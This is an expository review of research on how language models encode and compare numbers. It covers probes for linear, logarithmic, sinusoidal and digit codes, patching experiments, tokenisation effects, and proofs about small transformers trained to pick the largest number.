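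AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, studied the spacing itself. They took small groups of numbers around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the line along which the hidden states varied most. PCA does not use the numbers' values, so it can't stretch the line to fit them. They then modelled the gaps between neighbouring groups on this line as:

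gap between group i and group i + 1 = α · β^i

Each group is ten times larger than the one before, so a linear code gives β = 10 and a logarithmic code gives β = 1. A β below 1 means the code compresses large numbers more than a logarithm does. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), which uses the numbers' values to choose the line.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
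|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

All the PCA values are much closer to 1 than to 10. The value for LLaMA-3.1-8B means little, because the numbers were badly out of order along its line (a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 for the other models). The line also captured only 31% to 60% of the variation in the hidden states.

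Length is a problem here too, because the numbers get one digit longer on average from each group to the next, so a model that encoded only length would also get a β of 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked for this with random letter strings of matching lengths. In LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-2 Large, the numbers were well ordered but the letter strings were poorly ordered, which suggests that these models encode more than length. In Pythia, however, the letter strings gave almost the same result as the numbers, with a β of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.89, so Pythia's apparent compression could come mostly from length.

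The evidence for a sinusoidal code comes from a stricter test. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used models that have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. They fitted four probes to the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the residual stream before the first layer. Each probe assumed a different code, either linear, logarithmic, sinusoidal or binary. The probes had to identify numbers they had not seen during fitting, and only exact answers counted.

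The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect for most models and did better than the other three probes. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings had little wave structure. That model still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so a model can do arithmetic well without a clear sinusoidal code in its embeddings.

Exact recovery is a very demanding test for a linear probe, which reads size along a line, so a low score does not settle whether the embeddings also contain a rough size axis. Even a linear probe that explained 99.9% of the variance over 0 to 999 would typically miss by about 9 and be exactly right only about 4% of the time. Kadlčík and colleagues, however, take their result to contradict the finding that models encode numbers linearly.

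### How the findings fit together

A smooth, compressed code can fit the findings of both Zhu and colleagues and AlQuabeh and colleagues. If the code is exactly logarithmic, a linear probe will predict the logarithm perfectly, and PCA will show logarithmic spacing.

Even a probe that predicts the number itself can do well if the range is narrow, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is almost straight. If a linear probe on a logarithmic code is correct at 100 and 110, it gives 105.1 for 105. If it is correct at 10 and 110, it gives about 85 for 60. AlQuabeh and colleagues make the same point about earlier studies that covered narrow ranges.

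There is a further reason why a linear readout is weak evidence of linear spacing. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and a probe can use a direction that contributes very little to the distances. Take a code with two coordinates:

h(n) = ( ln n, n/1000 )

For the four numbers in the first table, distances in this code stay within 1% of purely logarithmic ones. But a linear probe can recover n exactly by ignoring the first coordinate and multiplying the second by 1,000. This may be why PLS, which is fitted using the target values, made the spacing look more linear than PCA did. Small sinusoidal components could likewise exist alongside a large logarithmic one, so a single model could contain all three codes.

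### Cacioli's analysis of distances

Cacioli, whose forced-choice tests found a ratio effect in two of three models, also measured distances between hidden states. Cacioli placed each of 26 values from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged the vectors for each value over the five sentences. Cacioli then measured the distance between the averaged vectors for all 325 pairs of values and compared these distances with what a linear and a logarithmic code would predict.

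The logarithmic prediction fit better than the linear one at every primary layer in every model. The primary layers were the upper half of the network, 16 each in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic code explained 83% to 88% of the variance in distance, and the linear code explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic code fit less well in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it explained up to 54% in the middle of the primary layers. Llama had the same spacing without instruction tuning, so the spacing comes from pretraining.

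These results rule out a code in which equal differences produce equal distances overall, but they don't rule out a sinusoidal component. Of the 26 values, 16 are multiples of ten, which a circle with period 10 puts at the same point. Cacioli did not test for periodic structure, because the plan was to do so only if the linear, logarithmic and power-law models all fit badly, and they did not.

The spacing also jumps at 10 and 100, where the number of digits changes. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) compared two predictions of the spacing around these numbers in six models. One used logarithmic distance alone, and the other added a fixed amount whenever two numbers had different numbers of digits. The second prediction fit better at every primary layer of every model.

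The improvement was small around 10 but large around 100. For numbers from 70 to 130, the rank correlation between logarithmic distance and measured distance was at most 0.44 in the five instruction-tuned models, and only 0.14 in Mistral. Adding the jump raised these best values to between 0.32 and 0.68. A similar jump at 150, where the number of digits doesn't change, made little difference.

These correlations don't measure the size of the jump, because Cacioli fixed it at 1 and the correlations depend only on the rank order of the distances. In this range, any jump above about 0.3 gives the same order. In a separate regression on the distances themselves, crossing a boundary explained 5% to 27% of the variance beyond what logarithmic distance explained. With such a jump, 99 and 101 should be much farther apart in the hidden states than 97 and 99, although the two pairs have almost the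 same ratio. If models compared numbers by these distances, 99 and 101 should be easier to compare.

Splitting numbers into tokens can't be the whole cause of the jump, because Llama-3-8B showed it even though it has single tokens for both 9 and 10. An encoding of individual digits, or of how the written number looks, could also produce the jump.

### The same number in different sentences

Hu and colleagues compared the vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences involving different tasks, such as expressing a quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), ordering, arithmetic, comparison and telling odd numbers from even ones. They measured how much of the variation in one task's vectors fell within the main directions of another task's vectors. In Qwen2.5-Math, this overlap was below 0.2 for most pairs of tasks.

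The relations between the numbers changed much less. Hu and colleagues could rotate and rescale the vectors for one task to match those for another almost exactly, and shuffling the numbers made the match much worse. Linear maps between tasks also gave high correlations, typically 0.80 to 0.90, but this measure tends to be high when there are few data points, and five sentences per task provide only 45 vectors. In sentences about odd and even numbers, the direction for size was almost at right angles (88.8°) to the direction for odd versus even, so a change along one would barely affect the other property.

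Other work suggests the code is more stable. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues extended the sinusoidal probe from input embeddings to hidden states in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025, first released as *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*). They used numbers in recipes, legal dates, medical codes and mathematical problems. In six models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families, the probe identified the exact number more than 90% of the time at most layers. A probe fitted at one middle layer also worked well at other middle layers.

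In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the artificial prompts did poorly on natural text. The sinusoidal code was present in both settings, so the probes trained on artificial prompts had probably also picked up other features of those prompts.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hu and colleagues measured all the variation among the vectors for a task, including variation from the wording of the sentences, so two tasks can share a few directions that encode number and still have a low overall overlap.

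A simple size axis is harder to find in ordinary web text. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) labelled numbers in web pages by their order of magnitude and fitted linear probes in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Even at the best layers, the probes explained more than 93% of the variance in the training examples but only 54% to 69% in new ones, which is a sign of overfitting. The average representations of different orders of magnitude also didn't lie in order along a clear line. Tokenisation may be one reason these results differ from those in Štefánik and colleagues' sinusoidal study. Gemma splits every number into single digits, while the models in that study have one token for each number up to 999.

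### Whether the model uses the code

To show that a model uses a size code, an intervention on that code has to change the model's answer. Bassi and Tomar replaced the part of a hidden state that lay along three size-related directions with the corresponding part from a number of a different size. Their probes became much less accurate, while replacing three random directions usually had almost no effect. This locates the size information, but they measured the probes' accuracy, and they note that the model's own output might not depend on those directions.

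Zhu and colleagues found a case where a model encoded a number's value but didn't use it. They gave Mistral-7B the sum 5678 + 1234 and replaced the hidden state at the 8 with the one from the last digit of 9999. A probe can read the whole value, 9999, from the new hidden state. If the model had used this value, it would have answered 11233. It answered 6913, which is 5679 + 1234, so it had taken only the final digit from the new hidden state.

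They had more success with the size of the answer. At the end of the question, they pushed the hidden states at layers 14 to 19 along their probe's direction for larger results. The model then gave a larger number 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output, though any larger number counted as a success. For 2936 + 3519, for example, the answer changed from 6455 to 12515.

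Two interventions also provide causal evidence for the sinusoidal code. Kadlčík and colleagues found four tokens in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999) that their probe decoded incorrectly, and adjusted the embeddings to fit the wave pattern. Errors on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik and colleagues pushed hidden states towards the probe's pattern for the correct answer and fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because this second intervention gives the model the correct answer, it shows that later layers can use the format, but it is weaker evidence that the format caused the original errors.

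The experiments described so far that measured the model's own answers all used arithmetic. The most direct evidence about comparing numbers comes from El-Shangiti et al., who asked models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. Altering the hidden states along the directions their regression found flipped the models' answers more often than a random change did. The models seem to use these directions to compare birth years, but they had to recall those years from training. They may compare numbers differently when both are written in the prompt.

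Cacioli's patching experiment used quantities from the prompt. Cacioli fitted a regression to the 26 averaged vectors to find a direction that tracks the logarithm of size. Cacioli then added multiples of this direction to the hidden states while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and compared the effect with that of ten random directions.

| Model and layer | Mean change in probability | Effect relative to random directions |
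|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 times |

At layer 5 of Llama, the effect was small but specific to the size direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, there was almost no specific effect. For that layer, Cacioli gives 0.001 in the table of results but 0.011 in the discussion, against 0.009 for random directions. The figures in the discussion reproduce the ratio of 1.22, so they may be correct. If so, the patch at layer 23 had about 40% of the effect of the patch at layer 5, but random patches at layer 23 had nearly as much effect.

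The regression may not have found the direction that the model uses. Each vector has 4,096 dimensions, so with only 26 vectors a regression can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including shuffled ones. Cacioli acknowledges that the fit was perfect at every layer, and many other directions would have fit equally well. As a check, Cacioli confirmed that the main axis of variation among the vectors correlated with logarithmic size, which supports the existence of a size axis but not the specific direction that the regression found.

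Cacioli concludes that the comparison doesn't use the well-organised geometry of the late layers, but a simpler explanation is timing. When Zhu and colleagues patched Mistral-7B during addition, changes at the number tokens had a large effect before layer 14 and almost none after layer 20, by which point the last token carried the result. If comparison follows a similar schedule, changing a number's vector at layer 22 or 23 would come too late to affect the answer, even if the model used the same code earlier. Cacioli cites Zhu and colleagues as having found that late layers retain values without using them, but their remark was about the token positions between and after the numbers.

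The choice of sentences could also have weakened the effect. Cacioli found the direction in plain statements about a number and applied it in comparison questions. If Hu and colleagues are right that different tasks use largely different directions, the patch may have missed part of the encoding that was active in the questions.

A more informative experiment would vary the size of the push. If a model compares numbers with a logarithmic code, a push that turns 100 into 110 should turn 1,000 into 1,100. It should reverse the model's answer both for 100 against 105 and for 1,000 against 1,050. With a linear code, the same push would turn 1,000 into only 1,010, leaving the answer for 1,000 against 1,050 unchanged. Zhu et al. counted larger outputs and El-Shangiti et al. counted flipped answers, and neither count can distinguish between the two codes.

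## Comparison by digits and comparison by size

With a linear or logarithmic code, a model turns each number into a single quantity and compares the two quantities. A model could instead store each number's digits separately and compare them one at a time, as people do on paper, without needing to work out either number's size.

### The digit procedure

For whole numbers without leading zeros, the procedure has three steps:

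1. Count the digits. If one number has more digits, it is greater.
2. If the counts are equal, compare the leftmost digits. If they differ, the number with the larger digit is greater.
3. If they match, move one place to the right and compare again. If no digits are left, the numbers are equal.

*Recursion of Thought* (2023) describes models that learned to write out these steps when a division problem required a comparison. For 153 and 159, they write that 1 equals 1, then that 5 equals 5, and finally that 3 is less than 9. The models could compare the lengths without a written step. A model that answers in one token has to make all of these comparisons inside its layers.

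Comparing digits from left to right never uses the size of the gap between two numbers. It can still produce a distance effect, as can reading only the first digits, because close numbers usually share their first digits. Of the 898 pairs of three-digit numbers that differ by 2, 720 differ only in the last digit and 16 differ in the first. When the difference is 50, the first digits differ in 47% of pairs. If a model makes more mistakes when it has to look further to the right, its accuracy will fall as the numbers get closer. Average accuracy at each gap therefore can't show whether a model encodes numbers as digits or as sizes.

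### Probes for single digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent a number's digits separately. They gave the models each number from 1 to 2000 on its own and saved the hidden state at its last token. For each digit position, in base 10 and in other bases, they fitted a probe that maps the hidden state to a point on a circle, with the possible digits spaced evenly around it.

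In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and 9 is next to 0. Levy and Geva fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200, counting a result as correct only if every digit was right. From layer 3 upwards, the base-10 probes averaged 91% accuracy in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Base 5 gave 67% and 72%, and no other base from 2 to 14 gave more than 16%. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its digit code can't simply come from receiving the digits as separate tokens.

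Levy and Geva also tried to read the whole number from one circle with 2,000 positions, but less than 1% of the results were correct. This test is much harder because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart.

The digit probes would also succeed on the sinusoidal code that Kadlčík and colleagues found, which places the whole number on several circles. On a circle with period 100, 47 is at 169.2 degrees. On a circle for the tens digit alone, 4 is at 144 degrees. The difference between these angles grows by 3.6 degrees for every unit in the last digit, from 0 to 32.4 degrees. If a probe rotates the circle by the average difference, 16.2 degrees, its error is at most 16.2 degrees. The nearest digit is wrong only if the error exceeds 18 degrees, so without noise the probe would get every tens digit right. The same argument works for the hundreds digit and a circle with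 period 1,000. Accurate digit probes are therefore weak evidence that a model stores a number's digits one by one.

Levy and Geva's intervention is more informative. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, flipped the hidden state to the opposite side of one digit's circle. This should change the digit by 5, turning 375 into 325 if the tens digit is flipped. The model produced exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds and units digits, and 10% for the tens. About half the answers were at least close, for example when the right digit changed but missed its target by one. When Levy and Geva instead aimed for a specific number along a linear size direction, they succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model seems to use the digit circles, at least for copying a number.

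### Errors that are close in digits

Levy and Geva suspected from the mistakes models make that they store numbers digit by digit. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and they report that models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. If models stored a number's size instead, noise would mostly produce answers slightly too high or too low. But a mistake in carrying would also put the answer off by 10 or 100, so these errors might come from the addition rather than from the way the model stores numbers.

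Their comparison experiment avoids this problem. They took all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 that differ in exactly one digit and asked Llama to complete prompts like "between 121 or 171, the larger number is:". In these pairs, changing a 2 to a 7 adds 5 in the units place but 500 in the hundreds place.

The last column of the table gives the errors expected from a simple noisy version of the digit procedure. In this version, the model misreads each digit 2% of the time, as another digit chosen at random, and guesses if the numbers then look equal.

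| Digit that differs | Difference between the numbers | Llama's errors | Expected from misread digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 100 to 900 | 8.1% (356 of 4,410) | 1.4% |
| Tens | 10 to 90 | 3.1% (140 of 4,491) | 3.4% |
| Units | 1 to 9 | 5.8% (259 of 4,491) | 5.4% |

A noisy size code can't explain these results. Among three-digit numbers, the ratio is at least 1.11 for every pair that differs only in the hundreds digit and at most 1.09 for every pair that differs only in the units digit. Both a distance effect and a ratio effect would make the hundreds pairs easiest, but Llama made the most errors on them. For the noise formula to give 94% accuracy on 441 and 443, √2σ would have to be about 0.003. With so little noise, the model would almost never get a hundreds pair wrong.

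Levy and Geva describe the errors as spread about equally over the three digits and conclude that closeness has little effect. But the differences between the digits are too large to be sampling error, and they don't fit the digit procedure well. With a misreading rate of 2%, chosen to match the tens and units, the procedure predicts far too few errors for the hundreds. If the first differing digit decides, pairs that differ in the hundreds should be the easiest, because the later digits don't matter.

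The mismatch could have several causes. Judging by the number of questions, each pair probably appeared in only one order, so a preference for the first or second number could have affected the results. About a fifth of the hundreds pairs must also differ in length, such as 45 and 345. And Llama may make more mistakes with this wording than with others, since its instruction-tuned version got 99.9% of plain numerals right in Cacioli's test. It would help to know which digits the model confused. If it used the circles directly, it should often confuse 9 with 0, which are neighbours on the circle but furthest apart in size.

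### Numbers that look alike

How alike two numbers look as text can also affect a model's answers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance.

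One was edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1. The other was a logarithmic size distance, which, apart from a tiny constant to handle zero, simplifies to:

size distance = 1 − S/L

where S is the smaller number and L the larger. This distance depends only on the ratio. In two further versions of the prompt, Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers inside "int( )" or "str( )", the programming notation for whole numbers and for text. The table shows how much of the variance in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the models.

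| Prompt | Size distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| Marked as whole numbers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| Marked as text | 41% | 31% | 62% |

For plain numbers, adding edit distance to size distance raised the explained variance by 12 percentage points. Edit distance alone explained 21%, but the other 9 points overlap with size, because numbers of similar size tend to share digits. Labeling the numbers in the prompt changed how much each distance mattered, but edit distance still mattered when the label marked them as whole numbers.

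These are ratings of similarity, and "similar" is ambiguous for numbers, so Marjieh and colleagues also set a practical task with a clear answer. The model had to choose which of two test tubes was closer to a required chemical concentration. In one example, the target was 785 parts per million and the tubes contained 685 and 791. The wrong tube, 685, shares two digits with the target, while 791 shares only the first. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly 37% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.41%.

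Marjieh and colleagues treat these errors as a bias towards similar strings. But the wrong tube always looked more like the target, so a model that guessed would get a similar score. At 47%, Llama 3.1 8B was close to guessing. Questions where the wrong tube shares no extra digits with the target would show how much of the error comes from the resemblance. The task also requires comparing two differences, which is harder than picking the larger of two numbers.

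### Two pairs with the same gap

A sharper test would keep the difference between the numbers fixed and vary which digit shows which number is greater. For example, 399 and 401 differ by 2, as do 441 and 443, and the ratios are almost the same (1.0050 and 1.0045). The numbers in the first pair already differ in their first digit, whereas those in the second differ only in their last.

| Account | 399 and 401 | 441 and 443 | Prediction |
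|---|---|---|---|
| Linear size code | difference of 2 | difference of 2 | equally hard |
| Logarithmic size code | log ratio of 0.0050 | log ratio of 0.0045 | almost equally hard |
| First differing digit decides | 2.2% errors | 5.8% errors | 399 and 401 easier |
| String similarity | edit distance of 3 | edit distance of 1 | 399 and 401 easier |

The error rates in the third row again assume that the model misreads 2% of digits. With 441 and 443, misreading a hundreds or tens digit can make matching digits seem different, so there are more ways to go wrong. The last row assumes that numbers are harder to compare when they look more alike.

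Both pairs should also be very hard on either size account. Yuchi and colleagues used probes to read the sizes of numbers, and these sizes ranked two numbers no better than chance when the larger was less than about 1.15 times the smaller. Their numbers were in different notations, and a model may read its own representations more accurately than a probe does. Still, Llama's 94% accuracy on pairs that differ only in the units digit suggests that it uses something more precise than a rough size.

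Separate digits don't guarantee the prediction in the third row, however. A model could store the digits separately and then combine them all, weighted by their place:

score = 100 × (difference in hundreds) + 10 × (difference in tens) + (difference in units)

Weighting the differences between digits by 100, 10 and 1 gives 100 − 90 − 8 = 2 for 401 against 399, and 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 for 443 against 441. A model that did this would represent numbers by their digits, but its comparison would depend on size. If the weights were slightly wrong, 399 and 401 could be the harder pair, because 399 has the larger tens and units digits. With a weight of 12 for the tens instead of 10, the score would be −16, and the model would choose 399.

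People show this kind of interference. Cacioli cites work by Nuerk, Weger and Willmes on the unit-decade compatibility effect, in which the units digits affect comparisons that the tens digits already decide. For example, 47 and 62 are harder to compare than 42 and 57, although both pairs differ by 15, because 62 is larger than 47 but has the smaller units digit.

Comparison by digits and comparison by size are hard to separate when the gap between the numbers is small. If two three-digit numbers differ by 2 and have different first digits, their lower digits always favour the smaller number. The same conflict occurs with a gap of 50 in 390 and 440, where the tens digits favour 390. The pair 420 and 470 has no conflict, but its first digits are the same. For the first digits to differ without any conflict in the lower digits, the gap must be at least 100.

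### How tokens change the prediction

Llama 3 represents each of the numbers 399, 401, 441 and 443 as a single token. The model receives all three digits at once, so there is no particular reason for it to compare them from left to right. Levy and Geva's error rates even suggest that Llama might be slightly less accurate at comparing 399 with 401 than 441 with 443, since it did worst on pairs where the hundreds digit determines which number is greater.

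Qwen2.5 and Mistral process numbers one digit at a time. When either model reaches the 4 of 401, it can already compare that digit with the 3 of 399, although it still has to check that the two numbers have the same length. With 441 and 443, it has to find that the first two digits match and then compare the third. The advantage for 399 and 401 should therefore be larger in these models than in Llama.

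Single-digit tokens also keep the digits in separate places. Hindupur and colleagues show this by patching Qwen2.5-7B as it chose the larger of 55 and 33. They replaced the hidden state at the last digit of 33 with one from a prompt that had 70 in that position. The model answered 30, which was in neither prompt and combined the 3 from 33 with the 0 from 70.

The same patch also made the model treat the second number as larger, so a position can carry both a digit and information about the comparison. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen compares numbers along directions that track size. However, their interventions didn't include pairs with the same first digit, so their results don't show how the model handles pairs such as 441 and 443.

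Four-digit numbers could be used to test the effect of tokenisation within Llama. Its tokeniser probably splits 3999 and 4001 into 399 · 9 and 400 · 1, so the first token decides which is greater. It would split 4441 and 4443 into 444 · 1 and 444 · 3, so the last token decides. If Llama's advantage on the first pair over the second is much larger than its advantage on 399 and 401 over 441 and 443, tokenisation is probably responsible for the difference.

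If a model with single-digit tokens writes out the larger of 441 and 443, its answer starts with 4 whichever number it chooses, so a test that scores only the first token would count either answer as correct. Qwen got all 8,010 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers right in Hindupur and colleagues' test, so a test of close pairs would probably have to use decision margins rather than error rates.

### How much of the representation is size

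Cacioli argues that digit structure is present but secondary to size. In an analysis of distances between hidden states, the logarithm of size had a partial R² of 55% to 63%, compared with 8% to 15% for digits. Cacioli presents this as an answer to Levy and Geva.

But the digit measure in this analysis was digit count, which is the same for 399, 401, 441 and 443, so it corresponds only to the first step of the digit procedure. Levy and Geva's claim is about which digits a number contains, so Cacioli's comparison doesn't test it.

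The choice of numbers would have made such a test difficult. Most of Cacioli's 26 values are round, and in 323 of the 325 pairs the length or the first digit decides which number is larger. The exceptions are 10 versus 15 and 100 versus 150. The model could encode the lower digits with little effect on the distances between these values.

The percentages are also easy to misread because they are shares of different totals. A partial R² is normally the share a predictor explains of the variance that the other predictor leaves unexplained. Suppose log size alone explains 85% of the variance, about the level in Llama's best layers. Partial R² values of 59% for log size and 11.5% for digit count, the middles of Cacioli's ranges, would then mean that digit count alone explains about 68%. The two predictors overlap heavily because larger numbers have more digits.

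Digit count has some effect on the answers. In a later study, Cacioli compared pairs with different digit counts to pairs with the same digit count and a similar ratio. The decision margin was larger when the digit counts differed, by 8% in Llama (8.39 against 7.77) and 1% in Qwen (20.94 against 20.70). The effect was clear only at wider ratios and was not significant for the closest pairs, so a difference in digit count seems to help little when the comparison is hardest.

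A fairer analysis would use numbers with varied lower digits, such as all 900 three-digit numbers, and predict the distances from log size and from each of the three digits. Even then, the share of variance each one explains wouldn't show which code the model uses to compare numbers. The units digit could explain 1% of the variance and still decide every comparison between numbers that differ only in that digit, such as 441 and 443.

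## Small networks trained to pick the larger number

A language model can represent the same number in several ways, which makes it hard to tell which representation a comparison depends on. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by training transformers that only pick the largest number in a list. These networks are small enough that the researchers could work out nearly the whole mechanism and prove how accurate it is.

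Each network has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. For 12, 50, 31, 49, it is 50. Every number is a single token with its own learned vector, so nothing in the input shows that 50 is greater than 49. The network has to learn the order from examples.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. They trained each one on 384,000 random lists, about 2.3% of the 16.8 million possible ones. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy on all possible lists, so they can't simply have memorised the answers.

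### How the head finds the largest number

The head works at the last position in the list. It gives every number a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Gross and colleagues calculated the score for every combination of last number and attended number, which gives a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. The rows were nearly identical, so a number's score hardly depends on which number comes last. Along each row, the score rose by an average of 1.236 for each step up in size:

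weight on n = exp(1.236 · n) / Σ exp(1.236 · m), over the numbers m in the list

Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. In the list 12, 50, 31, 49, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 50, 23% on 49, and almost none on the other two.

The head then copies what it attends to. A second table gives the effect of attending to each number on the logit of each possible answer. For most numbers, the largest effect is on the number's own logit, which ends up 21.7 higher than the others on average. Attending mostly to 50 therefore makes 50 the top answer. The order of the list has little effect on the answer. When the researchers removed the part of the scores that depends on position, average accuracy was 99.93%.

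Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, roughly 0 to 6, because attending to one of them can raise another number's logit more than its own. This rarely matters, since the largest number is 6 or less in only 2,401 lists, 0.014% of the total. The average error rate was 0.08%, so most errors must have another cause.

### Why a small gap makes the choice harder

Suppose the list contains just two numbers, a and b, with a the larger, and that scores rise by k for each step in size. The softmax then gives:

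weight on a = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − b)))

The weight depends only on the difference between the numbers. The table compares an illustrative slope of 0.5 with the average slope in the trained networks.

| Difference | Weight on the larger, k = 0.5 | Weight on the larger, k = 1.236 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The head's output is a weighted mixture of the two copies. If attending fully to a number raises its own logit by c and leaves the others alone, the decision margin is c times the weight on a, minus c times the weight on b. This simplifies to:

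margin = c · tanh( k(a − b)/2 )

With c = 21.7 and k = 1.236, the margin is 11.9 for a difference of 1, 18.3 for a difference of 2, and 21.7 for a difference of 10. The margin is positive for every difference, so this idealised head would always pick the larger number. An error requires a disturbance larger than the margin, such as noise in the scores or a copy that also raises a wrong logit. Close numbers have a smaller margin, so a smaller disturbance can cause an error.

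The formula also predicts that the margin stops growing once the larger number has nearly all the attention. With a slope of 1.236, this happens at a difference of about 4. If a language model's margin kept growing between differences of 10 and 100, an attention head with this slope couldn't explain that growth.

The gap matters here because the softmax divides attention between the numbers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) instead describes a head with a hard maximum, which puts all its attention on the highest score and so finds the maximum exactly, whatever the gap. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a hand-built head that uses each number as its own score, a slope of 1, and treats the softmax as a hard maximum. With an ordinary softmax, that slope would give the larger of two numbers that differ by 1 only 73% of the attention.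 Reaching 99% would take a slope of about 4.6.

A ratio effect arises if the scores rise with the logarithm of the number. With a score of k · ln n, the weight becomes:

weight on a = a^k / (a^k + b^k)

Dividing top and bottom by a^k leaves 1 / (1 + (b/a)^k), which depends only on the ratio.

| Pair | Linear scores, k = 0.5 | Logarithmic scores, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
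| 110 and 100 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

This is the same contrast as between linear and logarithmic codes for size.

The trained networks' scores are close to linear. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the slope averaged 1.22 across pairs of numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Linear scores suit the training data because the largest of four random numbers is above 50 about 60% of the time, and logarithmic scores would be worst at separating neighbours in that range. Because the scores are nearly linear, the mechanism should produce a distance effect but no ratio effect.

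### What the proofs establish

A mechanism that looks right might still fail on lists that nobody has examined. Gross and colleagues therefore used their explanation of the network to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every list directly gives the exact accuracy but takes far more computation.

| Method | Proved accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
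| Check lists with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Treat smaller numbers as a group | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The second method works because the head's output is a weighted average. For example, if the network is right on the lists 50, 31, 31, 49 and 50, 12, 12, 49, it must also be right on 50, 31, 12, 49. The proof also accounts for position.

The shortcut saves more computation on longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, checking every case would take about 2^148 operations, but the same shortcut gave a proof in under two minutes that average accuracy was at least 88.4%.

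The third method saves more work by assuming that every smaller number has the worst effect on the logits that any of them could have, instead of examining each one separately. This only works if the smaller numbers get little attention, so the proof requires a minimum gap between them and the largest number. If any smaller number falls inside that gap, the proof counts the network as wrong on that input.

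A gap of a few units is usually enough, as the logits show. When the head attends only to the largest number, the right answer's logit is typically at least 7 above every other answer's. Attending to a smaller number can typically favour a wrong answer by up to 43, but weighting by the smaller number's share of attention reduces this effect. Relative to the attention on the largest number, the effect is about 13 when the two numbers differ by 1, 3.6 when they differ by 2, and 1.1 when they differ by 3. A list can contain three smaller numbers, so their combined effect could still exceed 7 at a difference of 2, but not at 3.

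Gross and colleagues found that the required gaps were typically between 1 and 5 in the network they examined most closely. Relying on these gaps left out about 6.9% of lists. The full proofs leave out more because they also make worst-case assumptions about other parts of the network.

Close numbers therefore make the proof harder, but the networks usually get them right. In about 6.1% of all lists, the largest number is exactly one above the next largest value. The overall error rate is 0.08%, so even if every error fell on these lists, the networks would still get about 98.7% of them right on average. A known mechanism can have a clear gap effect in its attention weights but almost none in its answers.

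*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this kind of proof as a way to grade explanations of how a network works, because a more accurate explanation should support a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. When proofs treated the scores as a single pattern of rising size, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose scores fit that pattern better.

A loose bound doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. The scores come from multiplying four matrices, each of which contains some unexplained variation. In one network, the combined effect of this variation changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85, while the scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 7. But when the researchers bounded each matrix separately and multiplied the bounds, they got 2,732, which would allow the scores to come in any order. They also found no comparable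 shortcut for the copying step, so they understand what the step does better than they understand how the weights do it.

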